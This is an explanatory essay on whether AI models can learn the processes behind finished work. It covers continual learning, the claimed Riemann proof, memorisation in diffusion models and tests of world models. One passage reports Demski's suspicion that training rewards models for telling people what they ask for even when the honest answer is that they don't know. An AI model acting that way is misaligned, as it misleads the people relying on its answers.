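In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski about how soon AI will match human intelligence, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that better records might not be enough to show how work was made. Mathematicians rarely describe how they found a result. Benson-Tilsen counts George Pólya, who wrote about mathematical thinking, as an exception. But even the exceptions can report only what they notice. For example, nobody has worked out by introspection how long the brain takes to grow new connections after learning something.

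Benson-Tilsen says discovery consists largely of tiny failed ideas, brief combinations and moves that the thinker drops almost at once. Readers see only the leaps that survive. He also distinguishes originating an idea from copying it. Small children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves, then attach the word to it, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. In his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argued that a model's concepts are therefore mostly "in the data", and that the model can combine them in new ways but can't reshape them to fit a new situation as people do.

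Text fairly obviously omits most of the thinking behind it, but a learner may still be able to infer some of it. The first five rows of Rule 30's picture are enough to work out the whole rule, while the centre column alone can't distinguish Rule 30 from its mirror image. Networks trained only on questions and answers in modular addition still found a general method, though not the one people use. The question is therefore how far the finished work narrows down the process that made it, and whether a different process would do just as well.

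Demski thinks this is probably the crux of the debate. He grants that predicting an author's words isn't the same as simulating the author's brain. But he expects that the training data and the kinds of network that training can find already contain enough of what matters for ordinary improvements to make a lot of progress. Benson-Tilsen sees no reason to believe that.

### A learner that watches another learner

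In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an argument about how a learner changes over months and years. It would apply even if texts left nothing out.

Byrnes starts with what he calls "real" continual learning. The deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games, chooses an action using its current weights and then permanently adjusts those weights to improve later choices. It begins with random weights and becomes skilled over a huge number of updates, without copying an expert. What it learns later builds on what it learned earlier. Byrnes believes the human brain learns in a broadly similar way, and that no collection of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

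Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q network learn the game Breakout over a million steps, from random moves to skilled play, and learns to predict each move. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by repeatedly choosing the most likely next move. Would it keep improving for another ten million moves, until it was using tactics that it had never seen? Byrnes says no, although he thinks an ideal imitator would. His comparison of the two comes down to this:

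| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer that predicts the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses available | Every computable algorithm | Whatever a trained transformer can compute in one forward pass |
| What it has to imitate | The deep Q network, including its weight updates | The same |
| Result with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself | The transformer that comes closest to it |

This is a problem for the comparison between deep learning and Solomonoff induction. The code of a learning algorithm can be quite short, so the obstacle is running time, as it was with Rule 30. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps. He has not proved this, but nobody has a general shortcut either.

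The frozen transformer can't change its weights as it plays, so it would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading, to represent another network's weights through millions of updates. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. But one commenter pointed out that the number of steps that fit into a forward pass grows only with the number of layers, however long the text is. If each update took two layers, a network with 100 layers could fit 50 updates into a pass.

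Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, because its training data covers what he would have learned. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning itself, at least in a way that would extend to somebody spending years on a field that nobody has yet written about.

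He credits language models with deep as well as broad knowledge, and he explicitly does not conclude that they are stupid or that they can't possibly grow into superintelligence. His argument also doesn't depend on how much of today's leading models' ability comes from imitation. He expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, but as an algorithm that changes weights. In the discussion that followed, however, he made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on checkable problems couldn't teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

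### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often explains this with a thought experiment. In it, we remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. After training, we put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can read at one time. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

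His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so a reader has to understand matrices and how they multiply vectors before understanding eigenvectors. Within one forward pass, each layer can build only on the layers before it, and the model would run out of layers while working through a long chain of unfamiliar ideas. The model could write notes, but it would have the same weights on the next pass and would read the notes, like the textbooks, "with fresh eyes".

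A student finds a textbook unintelligible at first, but some weeks later the same page makes sense because her brain has changed. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

Byrnes disagrees with Newman and Benson-Tilsen on this point. He thinks the model would fail just as badly if its context also included the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century founders of the subject. In his view, even a complete record of the discovery wouldn't help a model that can't change its weights.

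Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, so he relied on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models also tend to struggle with large private codebases that are unlike anything on the internet. This evidence fits his account, but it has other possible explanations. Even if models could learn equally well from their context, companies would still buy training data, because teaching a model something once is cheaper than making it reread it every time. And models could struggle with unfamiliar codebases because they use long texts poorly, which more training might improve.

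### Notes, memory and new weights

The first reply to Byrnes is that writing removes the limit on depth. In a transformer, information can't travel from a later layer to an earlier one, so layer 4 at the 72nd word has no access to what layer 7 computed at the 12th. But each word the model writes goes back into the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words of reasoning can therefore carry out up to a million layer computations in sequence.

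The difficulty is that little information gets through each time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, one word carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a layer's activity in a large model consists of thousands of numbers. The critic who made this reply agreed that the bottleneck exists but thought models might manage despite it.

He also argued that stored context can substitute for updated weights. A transformer keeps some of the numbers it computed for earlier words and uses them when it processes each new one. Like the weights, these stored numbers are fixed during the next forward pass and shape its output. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write down a clear explanation. In later passes, it could absorb that explanation in the early layers and use the remaining layers for the next idea.

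Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and the model's notes would only make them longer. His critic replied that textbooks are written for people, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, notice when one isn't working, and try another.

To rule this out, Byrnes has to claim that no text could make eigenvectors intelligible to such a model within one pass. That is a very strong claim to rest on a thought experiment. But his critic conceded that current models are bad at this sort of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding a model for notes that help it in later attempts, on both similar and dissimilar tasks, and penalizing it for the notes' length. It does not test the proposal.

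In a small test, another commenter trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from step to step, to imitate a simple learner that chooses among slot machines and gradually finds out which one pays best. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. So a network with frozen weights can imitate a learning process for more steps than its training examples contained.

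But this case is very easy, because the slot-machine learner only has to track how often it has tried each machine and the average payout, while a deep Q network changes all of its weights. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion stored numbers could in principle imitate another network as it learns. He doubts that training would ever find such a solution or that the solution would run efficiently, and he isn't persuaded by published work on algorithm distillation, which trains networks on the records of other learners.

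A more direct solution is to move the context into the weights. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small correction to a language model's weights. Hartl and colleagues used the same general kind of correction to stretch their artificial fish. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning, and nobody in the discussion could show that hundreds of such corrections would build on one another as linear algebra builds on arithmetic. If the corrections did, he would be right that the weights have to change, but the limitation would matter much less in practice.

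Leading figures in the industry disagree about how hard the problem is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever consider it a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that it is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

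### How far known ideas can go

Demski accepts many of these criticisms. In 2025 he found that language models worked flawlessly as interactive textbooks on category theory but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way. Their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He suspected this was partly because training rewards models for giving people what they ask for, even when the honest answer is that they don't know.

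His main reply is that a model might achieve a great deal without originating concepts. He calls everything that follows from some combination of existing knowledge its "deductive closure", and people have explored only a tiny part of it. A field with 1,000 known techniques has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are surely useless, but no human community could try them all. Models might also go beyond deduction by generalising from known facts, which the connect-the-dots experiment suggests they can sometimes do.

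Demski thinks that this alone could transform AI research, where a professor's idea may take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If models could build it in weeks, researchers could test all neglected ideas and learn from the results. Benson-Tilsen answers that if the number of horses pulling a carriage doubled from one to two to four to eight, we shouldn't expect horses to pull a skyscraper soon. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

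Part of the disagreement is about what "creative" means. A calculator that multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before goes beyond what people have already written down, but nobody calls it creative. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever machines can't do yet.

### Three predictions and the Riemann proof

In July 2025, Benson-Tilsen repeated his view that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians. He also thought they probably wouldn't match the models of the time with 300 times less training data in that period.

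On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. By that account, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new even there, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The proof derives from an older argument by Stepanov for a related problem. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent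 for whole numbers. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude tried linking together theta lifts, a construction from modern number theory. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needs a chain of √X of them, or a thousand for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is strong evidence for Demski's claim about known ideas. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). It is harder to say whether the proof also contains new concepts of the kind Benson-Tilsen had in mind. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that no human has read all of the Lean code. He quotes the mathematician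 Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until people understand the argument, they can't tell which of its ideas are new or worth using again.

Benson-Tilsen's prediction also includes the words "on its own". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) points to months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician and thinks that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics. Alpöge's account partly supports both views, since he chose the direction and Claude then went further than he could. Guidance on this scale isn't always necessary. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most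 of them from a single prompt.

These results show that models trained largely on finished work can do more than repeat textbook solutions. They don't clearly contradict Benson-Tilsen's first prediction, which is about producing many good concepts without human help. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he had also allowed that AI would do very impressive things on "algebraic" problems, which mostly involve manipulating existing concepts, but he admitted that he couldn't reliably tell in advance which problems those were. The caveat is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because any problem that AI solves might turn out to have been algebraic.

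The results also do not show that models can recover a way of thinking from finished texts. Besides learning from texts, reasoning models train by attempting problems and finding out which attempts succeed, information that books mostly lack. Mathematics suits this method well because a computer can check a proof. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test".

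Much research has no such test, so Newman's and Benson-Tilsen's objection is stronger there. A model that has read many finished reports and few abandoned drafts can compensate by producing its own false starts and learning from them, but only if something scores its attempts accurately.

On the third prediction, about data, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters and reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2's level is much worse than that of current models. Demski answered that the budgets were small, so a larger effort might do far better.

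### Models that know only old texts

Researchers could run Byrnes's thought experiment by training a model only on texts from before a discovery. For linear algebra, the texts might stop around 1840, before the main work of Grassmann and Cayley. Researchers could then give the model a modern textbook and see whether it could use linear algebra, which would test Byrnes's claim about frozen weights. Or they could withhold the textbook and see whether the model arrived at matrices by itself, which would test Benson-Tilsen's claim about originating ideas.

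A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1840 than from the years since, so the model might be weak at everything. A second model, trained on an equally small collection that did include linear algebra, would help show whether the shortage of text caused the failure. Success would be more informative, as long as misdated books or modern editors' notes had not introduced later knowledge.

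A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested a stricter test, in which a system trained on no human mathematics would start from the axioms of set theory and have to solve more than 95 per cent of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be astonishing and would probably mean the system had come up with interesting concepts. He was much less sure about a score of 25 per cent, because the easier problems might need few new concepts. The Riemann proof can't settle this question because it draws so heavily on number theory that people had already written down.

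## When a model copies its examples and when it learns their rule

It is hard to tell how much of a large language model's output is new, because nobody can compare it with everything the model has read. Researchers can instead train image generators on a few thousand known pictures, or train networks on artificial languages whose rules they wrote. They can then measure when a network copies its examples and when it follows a rule that covers new cases.

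Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. The noise ranges from barely visible to so strong that it hides the picture completely. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the network's estimates.

The best possible denoiser for a finite set of pictures generates only the pictures in that set. A model that generates pictures by denoising may therefore have learned a stock of finished pictures rather than how to make them.

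### Perfect denoising returns the training pictures

Suppose the training pictures are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the noise in each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Training minimises the squared error between the network's estimate and the clean picture. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. All the training pictures are equally likely at first, and the probability that noise turned yᵢ into the noisy picture x is proportional to exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/2σ²), where |x − yᵢ| is the distance between the two. The best estimate is therefore

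D(x, σ) = Σ yᵢ exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σ exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/2σ²).

This is an average of the training pictures that gives more weight to closer ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) and *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) both derive such a formula.

The simplest useful case has two "pictures" that are single numbers, −1 and +1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

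D(x, σ) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

When the noise is strong, the estimate stays near the middle. At σ = 2, x = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.12, because the point could almost as easily have come from −1 as from +1. At σ = 0.25, the same x gives 1 to six decimal places.

In a common version of the method, a step that halves the noise moves x halfway to the current estimate. Real programs take smaller steps, but halving keeps the arithmetic short. Starting from x = 0.5, the steps are:

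| Noise σ | Position x | Estimate tanh(x/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

From then on, every step halves the remaining distance to 1. Starting at −0.5 leads to −1 in the same way, and only starting at exactly 0 leads to neither.

When x is near 0, the estimate is approximately x/σ². If σ is above 1, the estimate is closer to 0 than x is, so each step moves the point towards 0, and if σ is below 1, the estimate is further out, so each step moves the point away. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses the same two data points and finds that a single resting point splits into two paths, which end at −1 and +1. A Waddington valley divides in much the same way.

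The same happens with large sets of pictures. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which a training picture's weight grows as x approaches it, so the next step pulls x even closer. However many steps the program takes, it ends on a stored picture. So working step by step is not evidence that a model has learned a rule. Kamb and Ganguli point out that a diffusion model can make new pictures only if it fails to reach the goal of its training.

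In a diffusion model, copying fits the training data better than any general rule does, unlike in modular addition, where a memorised table and the circular method both fit the training sums perfectly. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore argue that theories developed for classifiers don't carry over to diffusion models. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new pictures, but a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can only copy.

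### Two networks that never saw the same face

Trained diffusion models do produce new pictures. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these pictures depend on the particular training examples. The researchers trained pairs of networks on sets of celebrity photographs that did not overlap, with between one and 100,000 photographs per network. They then started both networks from the same noise and compared the results.

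When trained on up to 100 faces, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, each generated face resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any of their training pictures. Their errors on training pictures also matched their errors on new ones.

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) quantifies this comparison by measuring how much a generated sample reveals about the model that produced it. This measure is high when models copy their examples and close to zero when models trained on different examples produce almost the same results.

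However, the two networks could agree because they share a mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks break pictures down into wave-like patterns that follow edges, which seems to suit photographs well. But the networks also did this with artificial pictures that a different breakdown would have suited better. So part of the agreement comes from the design of the networks rather than from the faces.

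### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli traced much of this effect of network design to two properties of convolutional networks, a standard type for images. The first is locality, meaning that a pixel's new value depends only on the pixels around it. The second is equivariance, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies, because it uses the same weights everywhere.

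They then calculated the best denoiser that has both properties. It uses the same weighted average as before, but compares small patches instead of whole pictures, so one part of the picture can move towards a patch from one training example while a distant part moves towards a patch from another. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

In the simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one, and each generated pixel depends on the 3 by 3 patch around it. Every pixel in a finished picture must then have the same colour as most of its patch. A single black pixel on a white background breaks this condition, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it. A picture 32 pixels wide whose opposite edges join up has 4,870,846 such arrangements of columns, including the two original pictures. Many pictures without stripes satisfy the condition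 too.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving trained networks and the calculated denoiser the same starting noise. They scored how well each resulting pair of pictures matched using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For networks without attention, the median was between 0.89 and 0.96 on four sets of small pictures. This is impressive because the theory predicts individual pictures, not just averages. However, the team had to use the trained networks to measure the right patch size for each stage of denoising. For a network with attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture, the median was 0.77. A denoiser that compared whole pictures did much worse, at 0.48.

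The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one leg doesn't depend on how many other legs there are. The pictures of trousers are new, but the patch method is a shortcut unrelated to how people make or wear trousers. A model can therefore generalise in a limited sense without recovering the process behind its data.

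Patches help because there are far fewer possible patches than possible pictures. With two colours, a 3 by 3 patch has 2⁹, or 512, versions, while a 32 by 32 picture has 2¹⁰²⁴. Even a small training set can therefore cover many of the patches. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the explanation to data made of separate symbols and finds that the advantage fades as the patch grows. When the patch covers the whole picture, the model goes back to copying its training examples.

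Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) calculated how large a patch can be before copying begins in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. Identifying one picture among 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If a noisy patch carries more information than that about the picture it came from, it identifies a single training picture, and the model copies it. If it carries less, several pictures remain possible, and the model averages them. Noise destroys information, so the model can use larger patches without copying while the noise is strong, but the patches have to shrink as the picture becomes clearer.

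They illustrated this by removing noise of strength σ = 1. Patches seven pixels wide gave the best results. Patches five pixels wide contained too little information, so the denoiser did poorly on both training pictures and new ones. With patches 15 pixels wide, it restored a training picture perfectly but did badly on a new one.

Hunt and colleagues also compared their theory with trained networks, including transformers and other networks with attention. The match peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. The patch theory describes these more powerful networks well only early in training. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other effects of network design and training.

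### Good pictures first, copies later

Training time strongly affects copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated face as a copy if the nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

For a network with four million weights, the generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it trained on. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 9.8 million for 32,768. With fewer than about 330 photographs, we expect copying to begin before the faces reach that quality. Doubling the network's width halved both times, so wider networks generalised and copied sooner.

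Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger training sets even when they used every example at every step. So the delay can't be explained by training returning to each photograph less often when there are more of them.

A better explanation is that all the examples push the network towards the features they share, while only one pushes it towards that example's own details. With n examples, each contributes 1/n of the average error, so learning its details takes about n times as long. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) used this idea to derive a lower limit on the copying time with kernel methods, which are simpler models that approximate very wide networks. They also found the same proportional delay in much larger image models, with about 500 million weights, and in models that generate text.

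One of these models, trained on 16,384 colour pictures, generated no copies when the team stopped training just before copying began. By the end of the longest runs, the share of copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest training set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones.

Favero and colleagues also repeated the test with two networks, each trained on a separate set of 2,048 photographs of faces, and compared them throughout training. At first they generated nearly identical faces. Once they began copying, they diverged, each moving towards its own training set. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which memorisation comes first.

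These results partly support Furman's view. Networks with enough weights to copy every training example learned something general first, but they abandoned it if training continued, so their preference for general solutions did not last. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a lasting preference only when the training set is too large for the network to store. For smaller sets, the training path has a strong but predictable effect, because the same network trained on the same data can generalise or copy depending on when training stops.

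Marion and Wu confirmed the delay in 2026 and consider it the main reason large image models rarely copy, since nobody trains them long enough for copying to start. They think researchers should now ask what models learn before then. In their experiments, larger networks copied sooner but also produced better pictures beforehand. On one set of pictures, the quality scores improved, got worse and then improved again. They couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen in similar experiments on another set.

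Copying is also easy to miss. Marion and Wu scored the quality of generated pictures as a group against the training pictures and against unseen ones, and the two scores stayed almost the same even as the model began to copy. A rising error on unseen pictures is a better warning, but it can come too early. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this error began to rise before copies appeared, and *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) treats overfitting and copying as separate effects for the same reason. Researchers therefore need to compare individual generated pictures with the training data.

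### A language with known rules

Nobody knows the full rule behind photographs of faces, so we can't check whether a network has learned it. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) avoids this problem by using an artificial language called the random hierarchy model.

Each string in the language begins as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces this symbol with a group of s symbols on the level below, further rules replace each of those, and so on for L levels. Only the symbols on the lowest level are visible. A finished string has s^L symbols, where L is the depth and s is the branching factor. Every level has a vocabulary of v symbols. Each hidden symbol has m equally likely replacements, called synonyms. The researchers choose the rules at random and then keep them fixed. No two symbols have the same replacement, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a finished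 string to its hidden symbols.

With v = 16, s = 2 and m = 3, each level has 16 × 3 = 48 valid pairs out of 256 possible. At a depth of five, a string has 32 visible symbols and requires 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 replacements. There are 16 × 3³¹ valid strings, or about 10¹⁶, so no practical training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

A network trained only on finished strings can still discover the hidden symbols because synonyms appear in the same contexts. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks group the lowest-level synonyms, treat each group as one symbol, and then repeat this one level up.

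The number of examples required depends on how strong the evidence is. To learn the rules at level ℓ, the network has to detect a correlation between a visible symbol and a group of symbols elsewhere in the string, where the two are connected only through level ℓ. The typical size of this correlation is 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)). In a sample of P strings, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√(v²mP). The two are equal when

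P = v × m^(ℓ+1).

The lowest level is easier and takes only about v × m examples, because the network just has to encounter each valid group. For v = 16 and m = 3, the approximate requirements are:

| Level | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 432 |
| 3 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 11,664 |

Adding a level doubles the length of the strings and triples the number of examples needed, but roughly squares the number of valid strings. Learning the rules can therefore be feasible even when there are too many strings to cover.

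Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on such languages and checked which rules the generated strings obeyed. The models learned the levels in order, and the number of examples they needed grew as the formula predicts. A simple program that grouped symbols by their correlations needed a similar number of examples. As the training sets grew, the networks' internal representations became less sensitive to the choice between synonyms, first on the low levels and then on higher ones. This suggests the networks had found something like the hidden symbols. The networks' design helped, because their layers combined symbols in groups of s, as the language does.

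### When copying comes before the deepest rules

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* tests a language with a depth of three, v = 16 and m = 4. Learning all its rules should take about 16 × 4⁴, or 4,096, strings. With 256 examples, which was too few, the model produced valid strings only by copying its training strings. With 16,384, fewer than 15 per cent of its strings contained errors before it began copying, so it had learned to write new valid strings.

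The most informative run used the language with five levels and only 1,024 training strings. According to the formula, that many strings are enough for the first two levels, slightly too few for the third, and far too few for the fourth and fifth. The model learned the lower levels one after another, but its errors on levels four and five became rare only when it began to copy its training strings. For level five, chance correlations in a sample of that size are about 3.4 times as large as the real correlation, so longer training could not make up for the lack of data.

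Copied strings obey the rules at all five levels, because every training string does. If we checked only the grammar, the model would seem to master the deepest rules just when it stopped writing new strings.

In the same experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 1,024 strings from the five-level language. The models made very similar predictions until they began to copy, although neither had learned the two deepest levels. So when networks trained on separate sets of faces agree, what they have learned doesn't depend on their particular examples, but they may both be missing the same rules.

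The artificial languages are also relevant to the claim that finished work hides how someone made it. The strings don't include the hidden symbols or the steps that replaced them, but networks can still recover the rules from enough strings. This is possible because every choice affects the statistics of the visible symbols, though choices at higher levels affect them less. An idea that a novelist considered and dropped may have no such effect on the finished book. Newman and Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore stronger for discarded ideas than for decisions that shape the final text.

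Models trained on real text and photographs seem to learn in a similar order. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on web pages and examined its writing at different stages of training. After about 10⁸ words or parts of words, it produced mostly unconnected words. After 10⁹, the phrases made sense but the sentences didn't, and after 10¹⁰, the text stayed coherent for longer. An image model began with textures, then produced parts of objects and finally whole scenes.

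This fits the idea that networks learn shallow rules before deep ones, but it isn't strong evidence that they recover a hidden hierarchy. Nearby words are usually more strongly related than distant ones, so a model that learned the strongest correlations first would show the same order without any hierarchy. Small language models can learn tree-like rules for forming questions, but human languages don't have a fixed depth or the same number of synonyms for every symbol. So we can't use the formula to calculate how much text a model would need to learn their deepest rules.

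## Whether correct predictions show that a model has the right mechanism

Researchers can detect copying by comparing a model's output with its training data. When the correct answers are not in that data, it is harder to tell how the model produced them, because different mechanisms can give the same answers in every case tested.

### Why equal test scores leave the question open

In *Position* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The language has two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding two b's.

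Such prompts never occur in the training data or in ordinary test data. After normal training, the models restored the balance in 43.7 per cent of these cases on average. The team then trained two more models further on such prompts, one with helpful examples and the other with misleading ones. All three kinds of model reached the same, lowest possible test error, but the share of prompts on which they restored the balance differed widely.

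The formula for test error explains how this can happen. If a string x has a true probability p(x) and the model gives it the probability q(x), the error exceeds its minimum by

Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), summed over all strings.

A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the error, whatever the model does with it, and rare strings add almost nothing. If a certain kind of prompt turns up once in a million strings, and the model gives the only correct completion a probability of 1 per cent, the error rises by less than seven millionths of a bit.

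Checking whether a model's next step is legal can be just as uninformative. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that stores nothing about the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, because all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible positions.

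### What a model with the mechanism should be able to do

A model that has captured a process should have an internal state that matches the state of the process, which is everything about its past that affects its future. For a taxi driver following directions, the state is the current intersection and the destination. For a given destination, the model should therefore allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, and at least one different continuation if the routes lead to different intersections. The difference may appear only several turns later, so checking only the next turn isn't enough.

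Researchers often look for such a state with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that they fit to a quantity such as the taxi's position. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it.

Interventions can test whether a model that correctly predicts a taxi's turns has the right mechanism. If it does, changing the activity that seems to encode the taxi's position should make the next predicted turns suit the new position. Researchers can also change the task, for instance by closing a road, and check whether the model still gives valid routes.

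The mechanism should also carry over to new tasks and greater lengths. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, define a series of increasingly hard sets of cases, each derived from the one before by the same step, such as adding a symbol to a sequence. They score a model by a weighted sum of its errors on all the sets harder than those it trained on. Because every harder case must follow from the easier ones by that step, the score excludes unrelated tasks, such as writing poems for a model trained on mazes.

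A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, as happened with the two best-known experiments on the question.

### Good directions and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using data that covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the models had no map. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some random variation, and the third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations.

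In the table, "Same place" is the share of cases in which a model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The other columns show how often a model's whole route was valid when the team replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Same place | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
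| Shortest, varied | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The team also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model didn't simply have a good map and make occasional errors.

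But the control rules out only errors scattered at random. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a largely accurate map. Probes could identify nearly every intersection. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model took the turn that would have been right from there at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. When they activated the code for an intersection and gave the model a turn, the code for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

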